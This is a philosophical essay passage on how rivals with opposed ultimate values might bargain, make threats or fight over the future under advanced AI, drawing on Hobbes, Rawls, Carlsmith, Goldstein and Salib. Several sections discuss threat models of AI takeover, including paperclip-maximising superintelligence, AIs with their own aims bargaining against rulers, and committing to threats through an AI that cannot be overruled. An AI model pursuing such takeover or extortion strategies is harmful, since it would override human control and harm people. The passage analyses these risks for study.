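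Rivals can also create *hybrid goods*, which serve both sets of values at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create minds that are very blissful and very wise. Similarly, suppose Anna and Ben have 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure (x) and contact with reality (y). Anna scores a future at x, and Ben at the square root of x times y, so both have linear values. If each takes half the resources, each gets 50 per cent of their best possible score. If they instead build one shared future with 6 units of pleasure and 4 of contact, Anna gets 60 per cent and Ben gets 98 per cent.

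This result depends on pleasure taking no more resources to produce in the shared future than in Anna's. The most efficient way to produce bliss might be to create tiny, simple minds that could have no contact with anything. If a mind that also explored the world felt only a hundredth as much pleasure for the same resources, the shared future would give Anna 0.6 per cent, and she would rather have her half. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this difficulty to be common. They doubt that any compromise could do much better than letting each group keep its own resources if both groups have linear values and each needs something very particular to get the most value from its resources.

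People with similar values may even have less to gain from trading than people with very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Claudia could make a good bargain with either of them. But Annie and Bob both want the same resources for worship, and nobody can worship both gods at once. Anna and Clara, the two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best, are in the same position. They can divide the universe in half, but they may find no further trade that benefits them both.

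Even when the gains from trade are small, Anna and Clara would do better with half each than with a costly war at even odds, so small gains alone don't give them a reason to fight. But a rival who gets 50 per cent from a deal has much more to gain by cheating than one who gets 98 per cent, and so will risk more to overturn it. Good trades between linear views are scarce, which makes enforcement more important.

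### One goal for everyone

Rivals could also agree to build one powerful AI that serves them all. Yudkowsky hoped that his Coherent Extrapolated Volition would help remove the motive to fight over an AI's values, since people's wishes would count no matter who built the AI first.

The plan works easily if people converge. If they don't, it gives clear instructions only where they would want the same things on reflection. Anna and Ben both want to end disease and prevent torture, so the machine could do both, but they would still disagree about the galaxies. The machine could leave the galaxies empty, which would be nearly a total loss for each of them. Otherwise, it needs a rule for settling disagreements.

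The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose 40 per cent of people share Anna's values, 60 per cent share Ben's, and each group places no value on the other's galaxies. Everyone has linear values, and the galaxies stay empty if the groups don't agree. In the table, *Nash bargaining* means choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

| Rule | Anna's group gets | Ben's group gets |
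|---|---|---|
| Act only on wishes that everyone shares | nothing | nothing |
| Majority vote | nothing | 100% |
| Maximise everyone's total satisfaction, counting each person equally | nothing | 100% |
| Nash bargaining between the two groups as equals | 50% | 50% |
| Nash bargaining weighted by the size of each group | 40% | 60% |

The third rule gives Ben's group everything, even though it sounds like a compromise, because his group is larger and each galaxy satisfies more people if it goes to the larger group. Anna's group would then have a strong motive to fight over the choice of rule, and the plan was meant to remove that motive. The two groups might also argue about who counts as a person for this purpose. A shared goal, like a border, has to fall within the bargaining range, so if Anna's group expects to win a war with probability 0.9, even half the galaxies will look like a bad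 offer.

Agreeing early would help, because Anna has more reason to accept a rule that treats both groups well if she does not yet know whether she will be in the larger group or whose AI will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the result of Nash bargaining depends on when it happens, because people who are already very rich will have only the linear part of their wants left to bargain over. But an early agreement would be hard to maintain after people learn who would have done better without it.

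### Whether AI could enforce a deal

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that rivals would no longer need to trust each other. It could also make bargaining much easier, because enormous numbers of AI delegates could search for deals that people would never think of. If they are right about contracts, Anna and Ben could solve their commitment problem before Anna's breakthrough. They could build an AI whose only task is to guarantee Ben his 55 per cent, and give it enough power to stop either of them from taking more than their share.

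Such a machine might also help with hidden information. Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plans. Anna and Ben could each let a trusted AI inspect their forces, report only the odds of victory, and then erase what it had learned. The AI might also examine their values, so that Ben could no longer pretend to be harder to satisfy than he is.

All this requires both sides to trust the machine. Ben has to be able to check that it will keep its goal, that Anna hasn't secretly made it loyal to her, and that her later systems can't overpower it. If one side builds the enforcer, the other side's experts have to examine a system that may be far more intelligent than they are. If they build it together, each side learns things that might help it win a war. An enforcer strong enough to hold both of them to a deal also has a decisive advantage of its own, so both could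 lose everything if there is a mistake in its goal.

Timing may be the most serious problem. The AI that could enforce a deal might arrive only after progress has made one side much stronger, and in between, the weaker side would have its strongest reason to attack. To avoid this, Anna and Ben would need a cruder arrangement that works sooner, such as inspecting each other's data centres or limiting how fast either may advance. This arrangement would only have to keep the shift in power small until they could build a better one.

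An iron-clad contract can also be bad if Anna and Ben sign it before they have finished reflecting, because it may permanently bind them to divide the universe according to values they would later give up. They could include a clause that lets them revise the terms together, but either could then refuse to correct a mistake in their own favor.

### Threats

Reliable commitment also makes extortion easier. Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her 30 units of resources. The mistreatment would be as bad for Bob as losing 40 units, so if he is sure that she means it, he does better to give in. But if he refuses, Alice would gain nothing and lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, so he has good reason to think she is bluffing. If she can bind herself to go through with it, for example by instructing an AI that she can't later overrule, the threat becomes credible.

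In this case, Alice gains from being able to do what Bob abhors, even though she has no interest in doing it. The more strongly Bob objects, the more she can demand. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill warns that groups might even modify themselves so that they would carry out their threats.

It can be hard to tell a threat from a trade. If Alice already keeps animals in cruel conditions because it is profitable, Bob can pay her to stop, and both gain. But if she starts keeping them because she expects Bob to pay her to stop, she is extorting him. When people readily pay to prevent bad things, others can gain by preparing to do them, which is one reason Ord's second kind of trust matters.

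Bob could protect himself by committing never to pay. If Alice knows this before she makes her threat, she has nothing to gain from making it. But if each of them makes an irrevocable commitment before learning about the other's, Bob must refuse to pay and Alice must carry out her threat, so the animals suffer and nobody benefits. Better technology for making commitments wouldn't prevent this, and could make it more likely if each side hurried to commit first.

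Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the benefits of trade. Suppose a good trade would raise the value of the future for Bob from 50 to 100, but a fraction f of all resources goes into carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on what he hates does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on what he loves does good, the future is worth 100(1 − f) − 10,000f to him. When f is half of 1 per cent, the value is 49.5, slightly less than without the trade. When f is 1 per cent, the value is −1, and he would prefer an empty universe. If harm and good counted equally, spending 1 per cent of resources on carrying out threats would lower the value by only 2 points.

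Many people think that bad things weigh more than good ones, and suffering may take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most of the moral views they consider are vulnerable to threats being carried out, and conclude that preventing this is worth a considerable sacrifice. They also note that people with better values may be less willing to make threats. Those people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

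MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. Groups that expect to gain from extortion would have a reason to oppose it. To enforce it, a court would have to decide what each side would have done if nobody had been willing to give in to threats.

There is very little public research on threats and extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who say they have not looked into the subject deeply, report that people who study threats are reluctant to publish because merely learning about the subject can make threats more likely. It is unclear how often threats between very capable parties would succeed, how often the parties would carry them out, and whether someone can refuse extortion without also refusing good trades.

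## Living with people whose ultimate values are opposed

People with opposed ultimate values already share countries, and most of them never fight, even without an AI to enforce their agreements. Political philosophers disagree about how they manage this, and some think such a peace is always temporary. Each explanation relies on conditions that a winner-takes-all contest could remove.

### Fear, gods and enemies

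The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live without a government. He thought they would be roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Equals have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people become enemies when they want something they cannot both have. Some people also fight for reputation, over trifles such as "a smile, a different opinion". Others attack because they fear being attacked, a mutual distrust that Hobbes called *diffidence*.

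Distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence, can start a war between people who don't disagree about ideals. Suppose two farmers are content with what they have, and peace is worth 90 to each. A farmer who strikes first gets 60, and one who waits and is attacked gets nothing. Each does better to strike if the chance that the other is about to do so is above one in three. This can happen even if each knows that the other isn't greedy, because he may still suspect that the other is frightened. Hobbes added that a few people who enjoy conquest can force everybody else to expand, because those who would be happy within modest limits cannot survive for long by defence alone.

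So convergence would not guarantee peace. Two people who agreed about what to do with every galaxy could still fear each other if each also wanted to stay alive.

In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone may do whatever they judge necessary to preserve their own life, and since nobody else can overrule that judgement, there is no limit to what they may claim. His remedy is for each person to give up this right, provided the others do too, and to obey a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who takes it back. He puts little trust in promises alone, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". One of the doctrines he says destroy states is that every private person may judge which actions are good and evil.

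This peace depends on the ruler's power, so a huge shift of power towards one party secures it rather than threatening it. That suits people who mainly want safety and a comfortable life, because a ruler with almost any values could provide both. It doesn't suit Anna, because a ruler who kept her perfectly safe but filled the galaxies with the varied lives Ben values would deprive her of nearly everything she cares about.

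The sociologist Max Weber, unlike Hobbes, thought that ideals themselves conflict. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, he argued that people cannot learn from science how to live. Doctors can keep a dying patient alive, but they cannot learn from medicine whether they should when the patient begs them to stop. Weber believed that people once looked to religion to settle such questions, but now have to choose between ultimate positions that no argument can reconcile. In a passage quoted by Ethika Politika (2017), he described the old gods as impersonal powers that "rise from their graves" and "resume an eternal struggle". He thought a teacher could show students which god a choice serves and which it offends, but could not choose for them.

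Weber compares opposed ultimate values to warring gods, but people who hold those values need not fight each other. In the translation printed in Crooked Timber's *Max Weber’s Birthday* (2014), his lecture ends with advice to get on with the day's work, which is simple if each person "finds and obeys the demon" that holds their life together. Anna can obey her demon without attacking Ben's. Weber's claim is close to premise 1, that reflection leaves people divided, and is little help in judging whether divided people can keep a settlement.

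Carl Schmitt was a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and publicly defended the killings that Hitler ordered the following year. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he claimed that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. By an enemy he meant a public opponent so alien that, in an extreme case, the two sides might fight to the death. One need not hate this enemy or think him wicked, and he may even be a good trading partner. Schmitt thought no general rule or neutral judge could determine when a conflict had become that extreme, so the two sides had to decide for themselves. In his view, a quarrel over religion, class or nationality can become political once it is intense enough to sort people into friends and enemies.

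On Schmitt's account, opposed values are neither necessary nor sufficient for enmity. But he doesn't explain what makes a quarrel intense enough to make people enemies, so we can't use his theory to predict whether Anna and Ben would fight. He also lets each side decide when its existence is under threat, which is the kind of private judgement that Hobbes wanted to end.

Schmitt came closer to the argument about high stakes in *The Tyranny of Values*, first presented as a talk in 1959. He argued that people who think in terms of values have to rank them, and then feel entitled to sacrifice the lower to the higher. Whatever they rank as worthless has no claim on them, and any sacrifice seems justified for the highest value. The formula for when Anna should fight implies the same when her stake is very large. But Schmitt's warning applies only to people who treat a value as something to maximise.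 Someone can value honesty by telling the truth, without wanting to conquer a country of liars to make the world more honest.

### Peace without agreement

Isaiah Berlin agreed with Weber that ultimate ends conflict, but he drew a gentler conclusion. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that people often have to choose between equally ultimate ends and sacrifice one for another. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy, within one person as well as between people. Berlin blamed much of the slaughter in history on the belief in "a final solution", a single arrangement in which all good things fit together, because anyone who expects it to bring lasting perfection can justify any number of deaths to reach it.

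Berlin's peace depends on people seeing each other's values as real goods. If Anna were a pluralist, she would see Ben's varied lives as a real good that she had chosen not to pursue, and she would give his future much more than 5 out of 100. But Anna thinks she has found the one thing that matters, and nothing in Berlin's argument would restrain her if she became powerful. Even pluralism does not guarantee tolerance, because a ruler could accept that there are many real goods and still choose order or glory over other people's freedom. Berlin's peace would survive a large shift in power only if the power went to a pluralist who also valued letting others choose.

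John Rawls wanted a peace that did not depend on who became stronger. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributed disagreement among reasonable people to what he called the *burdens of judgement*. Evidence is often complex, people who agree on what is relevant may weigh it differently, moral concepts are vague, and everyone judges partly from their own experience of life. Rawls concluded that free people will go on disagreeing about what makes life worthwhile, and that only state force could make them all agree. He was describing ordinary citizens. Ideal reflection would remove some of these burdens, such as a shortage of evidence, but people would still start from different experiences.

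Rawls then distinguished two kinds of peace. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win, and either side would have ended the peace on becoming dominant. Rawls called a peace that depends on the balance of power a *modus vivendi*. In an *overlapping consensus*, each side supports the same political principles for moral reasons of its own. A Catholic might believe that God does not want forced worship, and a Protestant that each conscience answers to God alone. Rawls's test for an overlapping consensus was whether the peace would survive a shift in power, so that neither side would start persecuting the other even after winning 80 per cent of the population.

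Anna might seem to pass the test only until technology improves. Rawls thought that classical utilitarians could join an overlapping consensus because people know little about the effects of institutions and laws have to be simple, so a liberal constitution may be the best workable approximation to the greatest happiness. Advanced technology could remove these reasons. If Anna had advisers who could reliably calculate when breaking the constitution would increase happiness, she would no longer need the approximation. She and her neighbours might discover only then that their arrangement had been a truce rather than an overlapping consensus.

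Rawls said that a society must keep people who reject fair terms in check, as it does war and disease. It can do that only while they are weaker than everybody else. His principles also don't settle what people should do with their fair shares, since they concern the constitution and basic justice. Citizens who all accepted them could still disagree about how to divide the galaxies.

Stuart Hampshire thought that Rawls hoped for too much agreement. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he argued that people will always disagree about justice as well as about the good life, and that conflict is normal in a healthy mind, as it is in a healthy city. He thought everyone still has reason to accept the principle of hearing the other side. People go through the arguments for and against when they make a difficult decision alone, and they do the same in public in courts, parliaments and wage negotiations.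 They can therefore obey a decision they hate because they accept how it was reached.

Institutions and the habit of using them hold this peace together. It is weak in a contest for the future because a party with overwhelming power can listen politely to the other side and then do as it likes. Hampshire, who had interrogated a leading Nazi as a British intelligence officer, did not expect an argument about fair procedure to move people who preferred domination. The losers in his courts and parliaments can also argue their case again later. If a tribunal permanently awarded all the galaxies to Anna, Ben would have no such chance, and he would be asked to accept a fair hearing in place of everything he wanted.

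In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray defended the kind of peace that Rawls considered second best. Some liberals tolerate other ways of life because they hope free discussion will eventually lead everyone to the best one. Gray preferred to seek terms on which different ways of life can coexist, an older aim that he traced to Hobbes. He thought this requires common institutions but not common values. But he denied that a regime that practises genocide or torture can be legitimate, however peaceful it is.

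Gray's peace depends on each side having something to gain from it, and the sides renegotiate when their circumstances change. Many people, such as a devout scientist with an atheist husband, also belong to more than one way of life and would suffer if the sides fought. But if one side no longer needs anything from the other, Gray has little to offer the weaker side. He could fairly reply that Rawls has little more to offer, because an overlapping consensus protects nobody once the stronger party stops believing in it.

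In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show, without assuming shared values or goodwill, that people who care only about their own aims, whatever those are, have reason to keep fair bargains even when they could gain by cheating. He argued that others can often tell who is trustworthy and will not cooperate with someone who isn't.

Gauthier worked this out with a simple model. Two people each get 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they don't. If one cheats a trusting partner, the cheat gets 1 and the partner gets nothing. People with a cooperative disposition cooperate only with those they recognise as having the same disposition. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that a cheat fools one of them. If half the population is cooperative, a cooperative person can expect

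1/3 + p/6 − q/6,

and a cheat can expect 1/3 + q/3. The cooperative disposition is better when p is more than three times q. In a population that is good at spotting cheats, honesty pays even for someone with no interest in other people's welfare.

This could work even between Anna and a paperclip-maker, which Berlin and Rawls could not promise. But suppose Anna becomes strong enough to secure 0.7 without Ben's help. She then has no reason to accept a bargain worth 2/3 to her. Ben could propose better terms, but if she doesn't need his cooperation, she does best by taking what he has. Gauthier tried to limit this by requiring bargains to start from what each side could have obtained without preying on the other. His own reasoning does not explain why a very strong party should accept that rule, though a weak one would welcome it. His morality also gives Anna no reason to be honest with people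 who are bad at detecting lies.

### The neighbours who like paperclips

A party's own values can still restrain it when it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Carlsmith thinks human values contain a good deal of this restraint. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip-making machine, and in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) he observes that people who fear such a machine often combine two fears. One is that it will kill everyone, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that it will steer the future towards something worthless. Carlsmith asks how bad the second outcome would be if nobody were killed or robbed.

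Carlsmith imagines a sect that arose in the 1960s, whose members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. Their one oddity is that they want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They keep boxes of them in their garages, and the richer members own whole warehouses. Their neighbours collect stamps, listen to noise music or practise Mormonism, and liberals do not think any of this justifies force. Carlsmith sees no reason to treat the paperclips differently, since the members have attacked nobody, even though their values are very unlike their neighbours'.

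Now suppose that members of the sect are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. Other people get richer by trading with them, but the sect grows quickly and owns more every year. In a few decades it will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that its members will keep respecting the law and other people's rights. Everyone else keeps a secure territory, very large by present standards, and nearly all the rest of the universe becomes paperclips.

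Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, because nobody owned the distant galaxies. The difference affects what people may do about it. You may kill five people who break into your house to murder you, if there is no other way to stop them, but you may not run over five bystanders to reach a hospital in time. The table applies his distinctions to Ben and four kinds of neighbour.

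| What the neighbours do | Whose boundaries they cross | What Ben may do |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips at home | Nobody's | Leave them alone |
| Lawfully acquire most of the galaxies | Nobody's | Compete with them lawfully |
| Try to kill Ben and take his land | Ben's | Defend himself by force |
| Torture digital minds at home | The minds' | Support stopping them by force |

Whether respect for boundaries lowers the stakes depends on what the loser values. Dan, who cares mostly about his town, would lose at most 1 of his 100 points if the winning sect left the town alone, and nearly all of them if it destroyed the town. Anna, whose values are linear, would lose nearly 100 points in either case.

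Anna also finds it hard to respect other people's boundaries. An *axiology* is a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse, and most axiologies take account of what happens everywhere, including on other people's property. To Anna, a stamp collection and a human body are both matter that could be used to create bliss. Carlsmith remarks that utilitarians with enough power have the same problem as the paperclip-making machine, since people are an inefficient use of atoms by either standard. Anna may treat rights as useful rules while she lives among people who would punish her for breaking them, but the rules become much less useful once nobody can punish her.

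Many people avoid this problem by holding that killing is wrong even when it would make the world better. But they often make an exception when enough is at stake, and Carlsmith notes that the stakes here could easily exceed any such threshold. Suppose Ben would never kill an innocent person to save a hundred others, but would do it to save a billion. If he came to believe that one galaxy could hold many billions of good lives, his rule would no longer stop him from killing someone to gain control of a galaxy. It would still stop him if he gave less weight to creating lives than to saving them, or if he allowed no exceptions. The way ordinary people qualify their principles hardly matters today, but it could determine how they would behave in a contest for the universe.

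Carlsmith gives a practical argument for keeping the exceptions few. The more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they will get either violence or uniformity, and probably violence in the service of uniformity. This argument is persuasive to anyone who might lose, but not to a party that is sure of winning and wants uniformity.

Private cruelty is a harder test because most people want to interfere, and Carlsmith agrees with them. Parents may not abuse their children in private, and he expects the same principle to cover minds that run on a home computer. He thinks that someone who woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who don't suffer should mostly leave them alone, even with the power to take over, but could be justified in stopping them if they tortured or ate conscious children. Stopping them is consistent with respecting boundaries, since the victims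 have boundaries too. Wanting to stop torture next door therefore differs from ordinary meddling, such as wanting to stop the neighbours' prayers.

But that answer works only if people agree about who counts as a victim, and they may disagree about animals or digital minds. Carlsmith admits that liberalism isn't neutral in such disputes and that people have to set its limits using particular human values. Enforcement is also risky. To be sure that nobody is torturing a digital mind, someone would have to inspect every computer capable of running one, and an inspector with that much access could become a tyrant.

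A future in which nobody crosses a boundary could also be bleak, because people who care about love, joy and beauty might still lose a slow and lawful competition. Carlsmith accepts that a good future requires people who care about these things to hold enough power to sustain them. He says the practical benefits of tolerance mostly come from cooperation between parties of roughly comparable strength. He thinks humans and AIs may be comparably strong, at least in expectation, during some crucial stages of AI development, which would give both sides a reason to establish tolerant arrangements before that changes.

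### Markets and elections forever

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar, are more confident in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that existing kinds of institution can cope. They define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government. They compare people who now fear a permanent catastrophe to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that early industry pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that capitalism would collapse. He did not foresee the welfare state, or how voters and markets would respond. Goldstein and Salib examine which of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI, the settlement of space and explosive growth. They think most would, and that several would become stronger.

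They are not very worried, for instance, about a few companies or countries claiming the stars first. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. Trade tends to move resources to those who will pay most for them, and a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that two sides with linear values can gain from trade. Suppose Anna's side is better at building engines and Ben's is better at turning matter into computers. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies permanently out of reach every year, so both sides gain if they swap technology and set out sooner. If the exchange lets them reach 10 per cent more galaxies, an equal division is worth 55 to each instead of 50. This is a good argument, and it applies even to people who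 agree about nothing else, but it gives Anna only a limited reason for peace. If she could win everything by force, including Ben's designs, she would have 110.

Goldstein and Salib favor democracy partly because it can make promises credible. They use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth. The two sides face a commitment problem, because the poor expect the rich to withdraw the offer once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote helps to solve this problem, because the rich cannot easily take the vote back. Democracy also lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and losing parties accept the result because they expect to win again. Goldstein and Salib think these advantages will matter more in future, when wars could be more destructive and a dictator could live for a very long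 time.

Goldstein and Salib think present constitutions would need to change. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could make enough loyal voters to win any election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. They would write such rules into constitutions so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

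To explain why they prefer liberal institutions to a well-meaning dictatorship, Goldstein and Salib compare two strategies. A small group of good people could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one, which gives an expected value of 10 per cent. Liberal institutions would produce a future 45 per cent as good as the best possible one for certain. Liberal institutions are clearly better if everyone measures the future in the same way. But suppose Anna cares only about how many galaxies she gets, and would get a tenth of them under liberal institutions. A one-in-five chance of taking them all would give her 20 per cent in expectation, twice as much. The example shows why someone who is unsure what is good should prefer liberalism, but not that someone with Anna's values should.

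Goldstein and Salib partly acknowledge this limit. Economists call a market efficient when nobody could get more of what they prefer without somebody else getting less. If what matters is pleasure, friendship, or contact with reality, an efficient market could serve people's preferences very well and still produce little of it, so permanently locking in those preferences would be more worrying.

The deeper objection is that liberal peace has rested on nobody being able to take everything. The model of the rich and the poor already includes this condition. Suppose sharing power would cost the rich 30 per cent of their wealth, and a successful revolt would cost them all of it. They gain by sharing only if they think a revolt has more than a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. If loyal machines reduced that chance to 1 per cent, a ruling group that had not yet shared power would have no selfish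 reason to start, and one that had already shared it could consider taking it back.

Elections depend on the same condition. Suppose holding office is worth 10 a term, and a party that has just lost expects to win half of the next ten elections. Accepting defeat is worth 50 to the party, while a revolt with a 40 per cent chance of giving it power for all ten terms is worth only 40, so it accepts. If the winner can abolish elections, accepting defeat is worth nothing, and the loser does better by revolting. Democracy becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier, but each party also has more reason to abandon it before its rival does.

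Goldstein and Salib offer several replies. New weapons might become so cheap that rulers have more to fear from ordinary citizens. That would spread power, though it would also let any fanatic kill a great many people. AIs might have aims of their own and bargain with rulers for a share, which would help humans only if the AIs' demands happened to protect humans too. Goldstein and Salib also point out that the best-known argument for AI-driven lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. This is a reason to doubt that one will appear, but it also means that liberal institutions have never had to survive one, so their long record of success is weak evidence that they could.

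Moral scruples protect the weak today, as well as the balance of power. Large majorities in many democracies could take everything from small minorities but usually don't, partly because they think it would be wrong. An even balance of power can also be dangerous, since two equally armed rivals may each strike out of the fear that Hobbes described. Still, spreading power gives some protection to people whose rivals lack such scruples or might lose them.

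Goldstein and Salib's best answer is that elections, divided government and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant. These institutions have to work early. The United States could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because the government was still much stronger than the company. It has no comparable authority over a foreign rival. The sect in Carlsmith's example breaks no law as it becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. A liberal state could trust the sect's members to stay kind, or it could restrict them for what they might do later, which would punish people who have done nothing wrong. It could also limit how much power any group may hold, whatever the group's values, but Anna and Ben would both find that limit easier to accept before either was close to reaching it.

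## Whether losing to a human is like losing to an AI

A cap on how much power any group may hold would apply equally to Anna, Ben and an AI. Many people who fear AI would find this odd, because they would much rather lose to another person than to an AI. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what justifies that preference.

### The parity argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give several reasons to expect a superintelligent AI to want the wrong things. Soares thinks the first such minds will be a tangle of parts with no clear goal, so their eventual goals will depend on small details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad values. An engineer who overestimates a bridge's strength will see it fall, but nothing similar happens to a mind that values paperclips above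 people. Reflection could therefore lead a mind to any of a vast number of consistent goals, and if value is fragile, nearly all of them would produce a worthless future.

Carlsmith points out that all of this seems true of people too. Human minds are also messy collections of parts, and nothing corrects Anna's view of pleasure or Ben's view of reality. Two people start out more alike than a person and an AI, but nobody has shown how alike two minds must be for the argument not to apply. If Anna has good reason to expect nothing of value from an AI's victory, the same reason seems to apply to Ben's.

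Anna may not be able to trust herself either. Her values could change slightly if she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. If any slight change is enough to ruin the future, she can't trust even tomorrow's Anna with it. Only her present self would be a safe ruler, and only for a moment. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but Carlsmith thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward this conclusion.

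The regress is absurd only if value is extremely fragile. Suppose each year's experience changes Anna so that the future she would build is worth 1 per cent less by her standards of the year before, and these losses compound. After fifty years, she would still build a future worth about 61 per cent of the best by her original standards. Most people are content to let their older selves make decisions, so they presumably think small changes do limited damage, or they care about something besides their present values. Once Anna accepts this about herself, she can no longer assume that a small difference between her and Ben is ruinous, and she has to ask how large the difference is.

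That leaves Anna three ways to respond to the parity argument. She can accept the conclusion and regard nearly everyone as a paperclip-maker. She can become less pessimistic about AIs, reasoning that if people can differ without ruining the future for one another, some AIs might differ from people just as harmlessly. Or she can name a relevant difference between humans and AIs.

Katja Grace's comparison of value to faces supports being less pessimistic. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so faces could be called fragile, but AI systems that learned to draw them from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Value could be fragile in the same harmless way if training never produces the errors that would destroy it. However, nobody can yet check how an AI would redesign a galaxy the way anyone can check a drawing for a missing nose.

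### What might set humans apart

People have similar brains and bodies, which may limit how far their values can differ. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases an exchange on this between Grace and Hanson. Grace suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, that have changed little while their other values changed a lot. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropologists have found that human values are extremely varied.

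Upbringing is a weaker basis for the distinction than biology, because AIs share part of our upbringing. Developers first train their models on a vast amount of human writing, which Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* may give the models many human traits.

Even if humans are much more like each other than like an AI, that matters only if they are alike enough. In the model of reflection as a partly random walk, two people whose steps had a correlation of 0.99 ended up separated by 14 per cent of the distance each had travelled. If a person's steps and an AI's have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 100 per cent. Suppose Anna is content with any future whose builder ends up within a certain limit of her. If her limit is 5 per cent, both the other person and the AI are too far away, and if it is 150 per cent, both are close enough. Her limit must fall between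 14 and 100 per cent for shared biology to make the difference between a good future and a ruined one.

Regard for others is a better candidate, because it can protect the loser even if the two sides' values are very different. Many people want others to get what they want, and a winner who gives Dan's wishes even a small weight might leave him almost completely satisfied. Regard for others could also stop the regress, since tomorrow's Anna may care about what today's Anna wanted. But some people have very little of it, and a ruler might lose it after years of absolute power. Developers could also try to give an AI this regard.

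Another possible difference is whether the losers survive. Someone who mainly wants to live out their life and see their children grow up could accept almost any decent human ruler, but would lose everything to a machine that killed everyone. Survival makes almost no difference to Anna, who cares about what fills the galaxies. But human victors have massacred the people they defeated, and a powerful AI might leave people alone. Survival also isn't always better than death, because a vengeful ruler could keep enemies alive to torture them.

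People may also prefer a human winner because a human is certainly conscious, whereas an AI might feel nothing. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and others who fear AI generally have no objection to minds made of silicon and are happy to care about their welfare. If a conscious and contented AI filled the galaxies with blissful copies of itself, Anna might consider that almost as good as winning. In a universe with 10²² reachable stars, a human ruler's own happiness matters much less than whether the minds the winner creates are conscious and how well their lives go. A human who thought consciousness unimportant could fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing.

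These differences give most people some reason to prefer a human winner. But they are differences of degree, and a particular human could be worse than a particular AI in all these respects except biology.

### Descendants who don't share our values

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson denies that a future without AI would be much safer for our values. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last hundred thousand years, and that this pace will probably become more than fifty times faster within about a century. If so, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, and some of us may still be alive when they become more powerful than we are.

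Hanson then asks how this differs from the fear that one AI will rapidly improve itself and conquer everyone. One possible difference is that the AI would be made of metal and mathematics, but he doubts that this matters much. Another is that the AI would change much faster, which he finds implausible. The difference he takes most seriously is that a single conquering AI is less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of people it has surpassed. In a society of changed humans, older people might at least retire and live off their investments. But Hanson warns that this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

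Carlsmith disputes the part of Hanson's argument about AIs. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because companies will design them to do human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith objects that an AI could do a person's job without sharing that person's values, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AIs have most of the power.

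A commenter on the same essay thinks Hanson also has a point that AIs may not unite against humans. Clever people could in principle band together and overpower everyone else, but they don't, because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a group. If AIs are similarly divided, a future war might have humans and AIs on both sides, and Anna could lose to an alliance of Ben and several AIs.

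Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's argument, that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values permanently, so perhaps we should leave our descendants alone too. He replies that almost any being is glad to have its own values rather than others. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. The test should be whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, be glad that they didn't fix our values. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have had reason to welcome its abolition. But Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with such changes. If the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after full reflection, they had reason to interfere by their own standards.

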